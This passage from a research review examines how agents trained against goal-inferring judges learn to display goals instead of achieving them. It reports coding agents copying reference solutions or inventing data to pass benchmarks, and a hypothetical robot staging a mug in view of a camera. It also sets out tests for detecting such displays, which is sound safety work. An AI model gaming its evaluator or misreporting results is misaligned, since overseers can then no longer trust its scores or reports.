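The main argument for distinguishing this from ordinary reward hacking is that when reward depends on beliefs about the agent, the agent's behaviour becomes a way to communicate. People's behaviour changes similarly when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some people to do a task and others to demonstrate it to someone else.

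In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Those in the "do" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. Those in the "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For one goal, moving up and then right was clearer than moving right and then up, because the second route also led towards another goal at first. The researchers counted how often people took the clearer routes to two of the goals, with three trials for each. The "show" group took them in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the "do" group (p < 0.001).

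In the second experiment, 58 people crossed coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost them points. People in the "show" group knew that someone else would watch them and then apply the lessons to a different grid. They visited a greater variety of safe colours and returned to earlier squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the "do" group. An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour also learned the true values better from the "show" group's paths. Both groups won about the same number of points, but crossing safe tiles lost no points, so these detours did not lower the "show" group's scores.

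Ho and colleagues model showing as

P(τ | goal) ∝ P(goal | τ)^α

The right-hand side contains the observer's posterior for the goal after seeing trajectory τ, assuming the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A higher α makes the demonstrator favour the clearest trajectories more strongly.

Training on a goal-inference reward can produce exactly this behaviour. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the judge's posterior and the starting policy makes every available trajectory equally likely. The formula for KL-regularized optimization then makes the probability of each trajectory proportional to

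exp(log P(goal | τ) / β) = P(goal | τ)^(1/β)

This is the model of showing with α = 1/β. The policy behaves like a teacher, although the calculation doesn't require it to represent a learner.

When α is 10 and the three kitchen attempts are the only options, the model picks the pose 61% of the time and the efficient success less than 1% of the time. In the second experiment, people in the "show" group also earned points for the task itself, which a reward based only on goal inference would not provide.

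Human demonstrations also depend on the actor and the observer both understanding that the actor means to convey something, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue. These judges usually lack that understanding. A judge that assumes the agent is simply doing the task will treat an exaggerated movement as ordinary evidence of the agent's goal.

The communication argument fits legible motion and recognizable skills, where the score measures what an observer can infer. It doesn't fit the drawer robot, which opened the wrong drawer before it had received any learned reward. It also doesn't fit a lone "{", which gives the judge no information about the answer.

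### Inferring a result and measuring it

A judge that assesses which goal an agent is pursuing can identify the goal correctly and still reward an agent that fails at the task. Ordinary rewards can have a similar flaw, since they can accurately measure the wrong thing. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The game could count every power-up correctly and still reward bad racing.

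Training affects the two rewards differently, however. A count of power-ups stays correct no matter how the boat was trained, but a pose stops being good evidence of the robot's goal once training has rewarded robots for posing.

Judges of success who see only part of the scene also have to infer the result from evidence the agent controls, and most of the success judges in these cases do this. The more useful distinction is therefore between measuring a result and inferring it from such evidence. But someone can check a success judge's verdict by looking at the result itself, such as what is in the sink, while checking a judge of goals requires another inference about the agent.

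The formal definition also assumes that both rewards stay fixed during training. In skill discovery, the discriminator learns along with the policy, so the same posture can earn a high reward early and a low one later. The reward predictor for the robot hand also kept changing, so a changing reward doesn't distinguish goal inference from ordinary reward hacking either.

### Rival goals, honest successes and accuracy

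In the kitchen example, adding "neither goal" to the judge's list reversed the ranking of the attempts, though the attempts had not changed. The skill discriminator and the score for legible motion depend on their lists in the same way. Robometer, the success judge in the drawer experiment, scores one instruction at a time, without a list.

Nobody writes a list of alternatives for models that reconstruct an instruction. The navigation judge used by Wang and colleagues and the weaker of the two robot scores tested by Chen and colleagues assign a probability to each word in turn, and the alternatives are all the other words the model could have produced at that point. This is why an apple in view could raise the score for "peel the apple".

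Dependence on rivals therefore distinguishes this reward from many ordinary ones. But this dependence comes from dividing probability among alternatives, so an image classifier used as a reward would have it too.

An agent that really completes its task can also raise its score with a display. The kitchen robot that puts the mug in the sink raises its score from 0.60 to 0.91 by exaggerating. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o already accepted most of the web agents' real successes, so better wording could add at most 8.4 percentage points, far less than invented progress added for failures. In mathematics, a correct answer nearly always earns the full reward without any display.

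Some judges of ordinary task success create the same incentive. For example, an agent might give up some true reward by turning on verbose logging to prove that it installed NumPy. But the incentive is particularly persistent when the judge scores the agent's goal, because even an agent that never fails can score higher by making its goal more obvious.

The last claim is that a judge's accuracy on untrained agents poorly predicts how it will perform during training. This holds well beyond goal inference. Lyu and colleagues tested how well several measures taken before training separated the patterns a model later exploited from those it did not. Exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, the false-positive rate alone had 0.937, and the judge's overall accuracy had 0.379, which is below chance. These runs used four judges, too few to conclude that accuracy makes exploitation more likely, but accuracy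 clearly did not protect against it.

In the drawer study, Luo and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports the same view. Fluri and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have low error in training and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. The result concerns learned rewards in general, so it gives no reason to treat judges of goals as a separate problem.

### Error, selection and intention

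A judge's error, a policy shaped by that error and an intention to deceive are different. The edited web attempts show only the judges' errors, because the judges accepted false claims but no agent was trained on their verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* also leaves open why an agent would write such claims. In the mathematics study, Lyu and colleagues did not count a judge's initial mistakes as exploitation.

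The drawer robot shows that a judge's errors can shape an agent's policy without the agent intending to deceive. Even *deceptive inflation*, as defined earlier, doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, tried to separate weak checking from deliberate exploitation. The researchers, from the company Scale AI, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed tasks in five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a *violation* only if the record shows three things:

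- a concrete way of bypassing the evaluation or misrepresenting the work;
- a knowing choice to use it, unless the act is deceptive by nature;
- an actual or intended effect on the grade.

Language models applied these labels. A first judge read the attempt, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another model settled disagreements. They found violations in 196 tasks and unearned passes in another 117 that lacked enough evidence to be labeled violations.

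In one of the weaker cases, an agent wrote the seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. In one violation, the task revealed the first six characters of the answer, and the agent invented a constant that produced a matching result instead of doing the intended calculation.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, two models had many unearned passes for very different reasons:

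| Model | Tasks passed | With violations | With other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The fall in violations doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra was less willing to cheat. The evaluations may have differed in whether agents could access the internet or the project's version history, and the researchers don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

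Many violations involved copying the reference solution from that history. The copied code can work correctly, so its passing test results may be accurate. The agent has broken the rules of the evaluation but has not necessarily misled anyone about the result. A violation therefore requires a knowing choice, but not an intention to deceive.

A false statement does not always count as a violation. One agent retrieved only the introduction to an article about artworks, then said that the article directly confirmed an item's place on a list. The researchers classed this pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing showed that the claim had caused the pass. Another agent failed to retrieve historical weather data, so it made up three temperatures and attributed them to Japan's meteorological agency. This was a violation because one of the made-up temperatures entered the graded answer.

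The study also has a category for deliberate attempts to game the evaluation that failed to affect the grade, for example because something blocked them. These attempts did not cause the checker to make an error.

Deciding whether an agent acted knowingly requires inferring its goals. In one case, the evidence included an agent's request for the "verbatim" source of a test file. An agent that copied the same file after a more neutrally worded request would leave less evidence of intent, so the wording of the request could affect how the agent's behavior is labeled.

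People also found these distinctions difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts as legitimate, unearned or a violation, and agreed on 31. The same researcher gave the harsher label in all eight disagreements. The language-model judges matched the agreed label in all 31 cases, but this doesn't show how accurate they were on the other eight.

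## How to tell a display from real pursuit of the goal

Two Scale AI researchers read the same records of 39 attempts and disagreed about eight of them. A single record often fits both a display and real pursuit of the goal, so stronger tests change something and compare the results. A tester can add a second measure of the outcome or a second judge, or change the scene, the instruction or the trajectory. An agent that pursues the goal should adapt its behaviour to still reach it, while a display should depend on what the judge can see.

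### Measuring the outcome outside the judge

A pressure sensor in the bottom of the sink can detect whether the mug is there. As long as neither the kitchen robot nor its judge receives the readings, training can't reward the robot for fooling the sensor. If the judge's scores rise but the sensor doesn't detect mugs more often, the judge is rewarding something other than getting mugs into the sink.

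In the drawer experiment, the simulator's record of positions and contacts served this purpose, but Luo and colleagues still had to decide what to count. Their count of wrong-object failures leaves out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. When they counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres, the increase was 15.7 percentage points under Robometer, instead of 10.9, and 5.0 points under true completion.

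Language models are poor substitutes for a direct measure of side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several automated judges' assessments of web agents' attempts with experts' labels. The judges read the agent's steps and a text version of the final page. Those built on general language models had F1 scores of at least 84% for recognizing needless repetition, but only 27 to 34% for unintended side effects. The side-effect scores are imprecise because few of the attempts had side effects.

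An outcome measure can't show why an attempt failed. A robot that drops the mug on the way to the sink and one that only poses with it both leave the sink empty. An outcome measure also can't detect display during a successful attempt, such as a needlessly wide swing of the arm.

Measuring the outcome takes almost no effort in a simulator. On a real robot, labelling every training attempt by hand would remove the reason for using a learned reward, but labelling a random sample of 200 attempts is enough to estimate the success rate to within about 7 percentage points. The developer should also leave some measurements unused until the end, because choosing between policies by their sensor readings favours any that happen to produce good readings without achieving the goal.

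### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

When no instrument can measure the outcome, a tester can have a stronger judge, held out of training, score the same attempts. The tester looks for a growing gap between its scores and those of the training judge, which supplied the reward. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.85 while the held-out judge's rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.30, and most of the improvement appears only in the training judge's scores.

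Such a comparison can take many model calls. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models for medical and scientific answers, and at every check each model had to judge each criterion for each of 300 test questions. With 20 criteria per question, that would be 18,000 calls per check. The panel rejected a credit only when all three models agreed to reject it, so its figures probably understate the problem.

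They also found a signal that needs no second judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The trained model writes ten answers to each question with the grading criteria in its prompt. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of these answers, once without the criteria in the prompt and once with them. The gap is the average without the criteria minus the average with them. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer without the criteria as it would with them.

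In all four main runs, this gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. A developer can therefore use the signal to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which display the model has learned. The signal works only where a written list of criteria exists.

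A held-out judge can make the same mistakes as the training judge. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the refusals that misled one training judge also misled the stronger model it had learned from. Judges that assess goals pose a further problem, because both may correctly infer that the posing robot has the instructed goal. The gap between their scores then stays small even though the mug never reaches the sink. The held-out judge should therefore assess whether the task succeeded, even if the training judge assesses goals.

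### How accurately models infer goals

Before relying on a goal judge, a tester needs to know how often it names the right goal when nobody has trained the agent to influence it. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of actions from four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The models had to divide a total probability of one among the possible goals, about 14 on average. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability or tied for it.

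The researchers compared the models with a method based on *landmarks*, actions an agent must take to reach a given goal. This method favours the goal for which the agent has performed the largest share of the landmarks.

| Method | Correct, 10% of actions seen | Correct, all actions seen | Precision, all actions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
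| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

Precision is lower when several goals tie. GPT-OSS-20B did well with few actions partly because it named almost five goals on average. GPT-4o hardly improved with more evidence, and its explanations contradicted its scores. In one case, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether a display influenced its verdict.

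*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated pedestrians who could be heading for any of 24 places. Given a complete path and earlier paths by the same pedestrian, the best learned model identified the right destination 55.6% of the time, or 56.9% for pedestrians it hadn't encountered in training. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

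A Bayesian planner did much better, at 93.1%. It works like the inverse planning that Baker and colleagues described. It assumes that people take nearly the shortest path, which matches how the simulator generated the paths but would not hold for agents trained to reveal their destinations. Most of the planner's advantage came at the end of the path. After half the path, it was slightly less accurate than the learned model, at 34.8% against 36.3%, and after 90% of the path it was right 67.7% of the time.

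Judges that watch video may see the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) paired 200 questions with simpler ones about the visible facts needed to answer them. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86% of the simpler questions correctly, but their accuracy on the original questions was 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points lower.

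### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A different approach asks how much a goal helps to predict what the agent does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, formalized this as *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They represent a goal by a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average utility an agent could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies represent agents that share a goal but differ in skill. The measure uses the one that best predicts the actual policy π:

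MEG(π, U) = max E_π[ Σ (log π_U(d | x) − log(1/n)) ]

The maximum is over the predicting policies π_U, and E_π is the average over the actual agent's behaviour. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, where d is the option chosen, x is what the agent observed and n is the number of options. The second logarithm subtracts the accuracy of a random guess, so an agent that chooses completely at random scores zero.

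In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability. The mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

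The measure describes behaviour only in the situations the tester has tried. Suppose a robot's only choice, at the end of each attempt, is whether to move the mug between the counter and the sink or leave it where it is. If the mug is always in the sink already, a robot that never moves it scores 0.69 for the goal of having the mug in the sink. If the tester first puts the mug back on the counter in half of the trials, that robot is right only half the time and its score falls to zero. A robot that moves the mug to the sink when it is on the counter, and otherwise leaves it alone, still scores 0.69.

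MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. They also point out that the result depends heavily on which outcome the tester measures. If U rewards a camera image in which the mug appears to be in the sink, a robot that stages the image can get the maximum score. Easy tasks also provide little evidence. In a small grid world, scores for the intended goal fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more policies could then do well without aiming for it.

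### Disturbing the scene after the display

A good disturbance undoes the result while leaving the display intact, or does the reverse. Suppose the judge watches the kitchen through a ceiling camera and the robot has a camera on its wrist. After the robot puts the mug in the sink, the tester moves it to the counter behind the sink, where the ceiling camera still seems to show it inside. A robot that pursues the goal should put it back. In a second trial, the tester leaves the mug in the sink but blocks the ceiling camera's view. If the robot lifts the mug back into view, it is responding to what the judge can see.

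A robot that corrects the first disturbance and ignores the second behaves as though it wants the mug in the sink. Ignoring the first and correcting the second is strong evidence of a display. But a robot may also fail to correct a disturbance because it made a mistake or lacks the skill. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through small text-based mazes. They trained a probe to reconstruct the agent's picture of the maze from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one.

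An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three examples in which the same model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved that way anyway.

The tester can check for such problems by starting new attempts from the disturbed scene. If the robot puts the mug in the sink in 85% of these new attempts but in only 20% of trials after a disturbance, lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference. An innocent explanation is still possible, because training attempts may always have ended once the mug seemed to be in the sink, so the robot never learned to act after that point. The test also takes more work than watching videos, since someone has to intervene during each trial and run the control attempts.

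### Odd actions without a judge

Arghal and colleagues' experiments also show why an odd-looking action is weak evidence of a display. In one maze, the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took the agent off the shortest route, 75% went towards the key.

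In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without the key.

No judge scored these runs, and nobody had trained the agent to make its goal in the maze obvious. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associated keys with progress in games. An observer who didn't know this might mistake the detour for an attempt to look purposeful.

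The ordinary agent picks up the useless key in 17% of runs. If an agent trained to display its goal would do so in 30%, seeing one pickup would multiply the odds of a display by about 1.8. A tester who began with a 10% suspicion should then raise it only to about 16%. The tester therefore also needs to know how often the policy picked up the key before training. An increase is better evidence than the action itself, though training can also strengthen habits that have nothing to do with the judge.

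Unlike some other changes to the maze, rotating it, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. Such changes show whether an agent depends on one particular layout, but they can't distinguish real pursuit of the goal from a display that works equally well in every layout.

### Changing the instruction

If the tester replaces "put the mug in the sink" with "put the plate in the sink", both the display and the result should change. If the robot holds the plate out towards the sink but puts neither object in it, the instruction is affecting only the display. If the robot keeps handling the mug, it may not be using the instruction at all.

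*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test requires the right scenes. It compared robot policies trained on camera images alone with policies that also received instructions. The table shows success rates on four sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

| Task set | Tasks that fit each scene | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
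| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, a robot can succeed without using the instruction because the scene reveals the task. Lian and colleagues express the limit as

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side measures how much the robot's actions reveal about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who sees only the scene. If each scene has only one possible instruction, both sides are zero. If four instructions are equally likely in a kitchen, the robot's actions can reveal at most two bits about the instruction.

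To make policies use the instruction, Lian and colleagues added a term to the training that rewards

log p(instruction | action, scene) − log p(instruction | scene)

This is close to a goal-inference reward, since it rises when the action makes the instruction easier to infer. The policy also had to imitate demonstrations of the tasks, which limits how much it can put on a display instead of doing them. On a separate set of simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

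An instruction-change test can miss a display that accompanies real success, because the two change together. The test also requires a competent judge, so the tester should first check the judge by giving it the same trajectory with the new instruction. Robometer failed this check when the new instruction named a different drawer. Most of the effort goes into building scenes that suit several instructions and running enough attempts for each.

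### Removing the suspected telltale action

A tester can check whether an action is a display by removing it and seeing whether the judge's score and the task's success change. In the kitchen example, the exaggerated success, with a wide swing of the arm, scored 0.91, and the efficient one scored 0.60. If the mug still reaches the sink without the swing, the swing was a display that added 0.31 to the score. If success falls along with the score, the swing was helping with the task. If neither changes, the action may be only a habit. Picking up a useless key would count as a display only if it raised some judge's score.

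Actions that a judge model rates low for usefulness are good candidates for a tester to remove. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* found that asking a judge model whether each action helped achieve the goal separated useful actions from idle ones fairly well. Asking whether the task would succeed gave similar scores to all the actions in a trajectory.

Cutting an action out of a video can leave a record of something that could never have happened, such as a mug jumping across the room. Mohammadi avoided this in the simulated support desk by editing the list of actions and rerunning it from the start, so that the simulation produced every later observation. Each edited run also needs to be compared with its original, because a judge may flag both, as the reply-only judge did at that desk.

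The tester should also remove something the task requires, to check that the judge notices. *AgentVidBench* (2026) lists three to seven pieces of evidence an agent needs to answer each of its 100 questions about videos. In controlled experiments, its judge accepted evidence from different tools and in different formats, but penalized records that lacked the evidence. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead adds extra steps to a correct trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the longer version.

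A removal test shows that an action raises the score without helping to achieve the goal, but not that the action does harm. The test works poorly when a display lasts the whole trajectory or when the same movement both signals the goal and advances it. Replaying a trajectory without the action is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot has to repeat the attempt with the action blocked.

### A procedure for one household robot

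An imagined robot puts dishes wherever its user asks and writes short notes about what it is doing. Its reward comes from a goal judge that watches through a ceiling camera.

Before training:

1. Install a pressure sensor in the sink and decide which failures and side effects to count, such as dropped mugs, broken plates and dishes left behind the sink.
2. Choose a stronger success judge with its own camera angle, and keep its scores out of training. Test both judges on ordinary attempts with known results.
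3. Run the starting policy 300 times in scenes that allow several instructions. Have a person label the attempts, then run the check before training and an exposure audit. Record how often the robot already makes odd movements.
4. Add the "neither goal" option and hide the robot's written reasoning from the judge. In a simulator, use re-rendering if the check predicts a problem. Score the same 300 attempts again with the revised judge.

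During training:

5. After every 25 rounds, run 200 new attempts and compare the training judge, the held-out judge and the sensor. The results might look like this:

| Round | Training judge's average score | Held-out judge's average score | Mug in sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 54% |

6. Pause training at round 50, because after round 25 only the training judge's score rose substantially. Watch the failed attempts with the highest scores. Suppose that in many of them the robot has left the mug on the counter behind the sink, and that in many successful attempts it now swings its arm wide.

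After training stops:

7. Move the mug from the sink to the counter behind it and see whether the robot puts it back. In other trials, leave the mug in the sink and block the ceiling camera. Run new attempts from the same scenes to check that the robot is capable of the correction.
8. Ask for the plate instead of the mug. If the robot now leaves the plate behind the sink, the instruction determines which object it uses in the display.
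9. Replay the successful attempts without the wide swing and compare each with its original, using both the judge's score and the sensor.
10. If the tests confirm that the robot is staging the result, move the judge's camera, return to step 3 and resume training from the policy saved at round 25. If the swing raises only the score, keep it if people in the kitchen find the robot easier to work with. Otherwise, subtract a small amount from the reward for the extra distance the arm travels.
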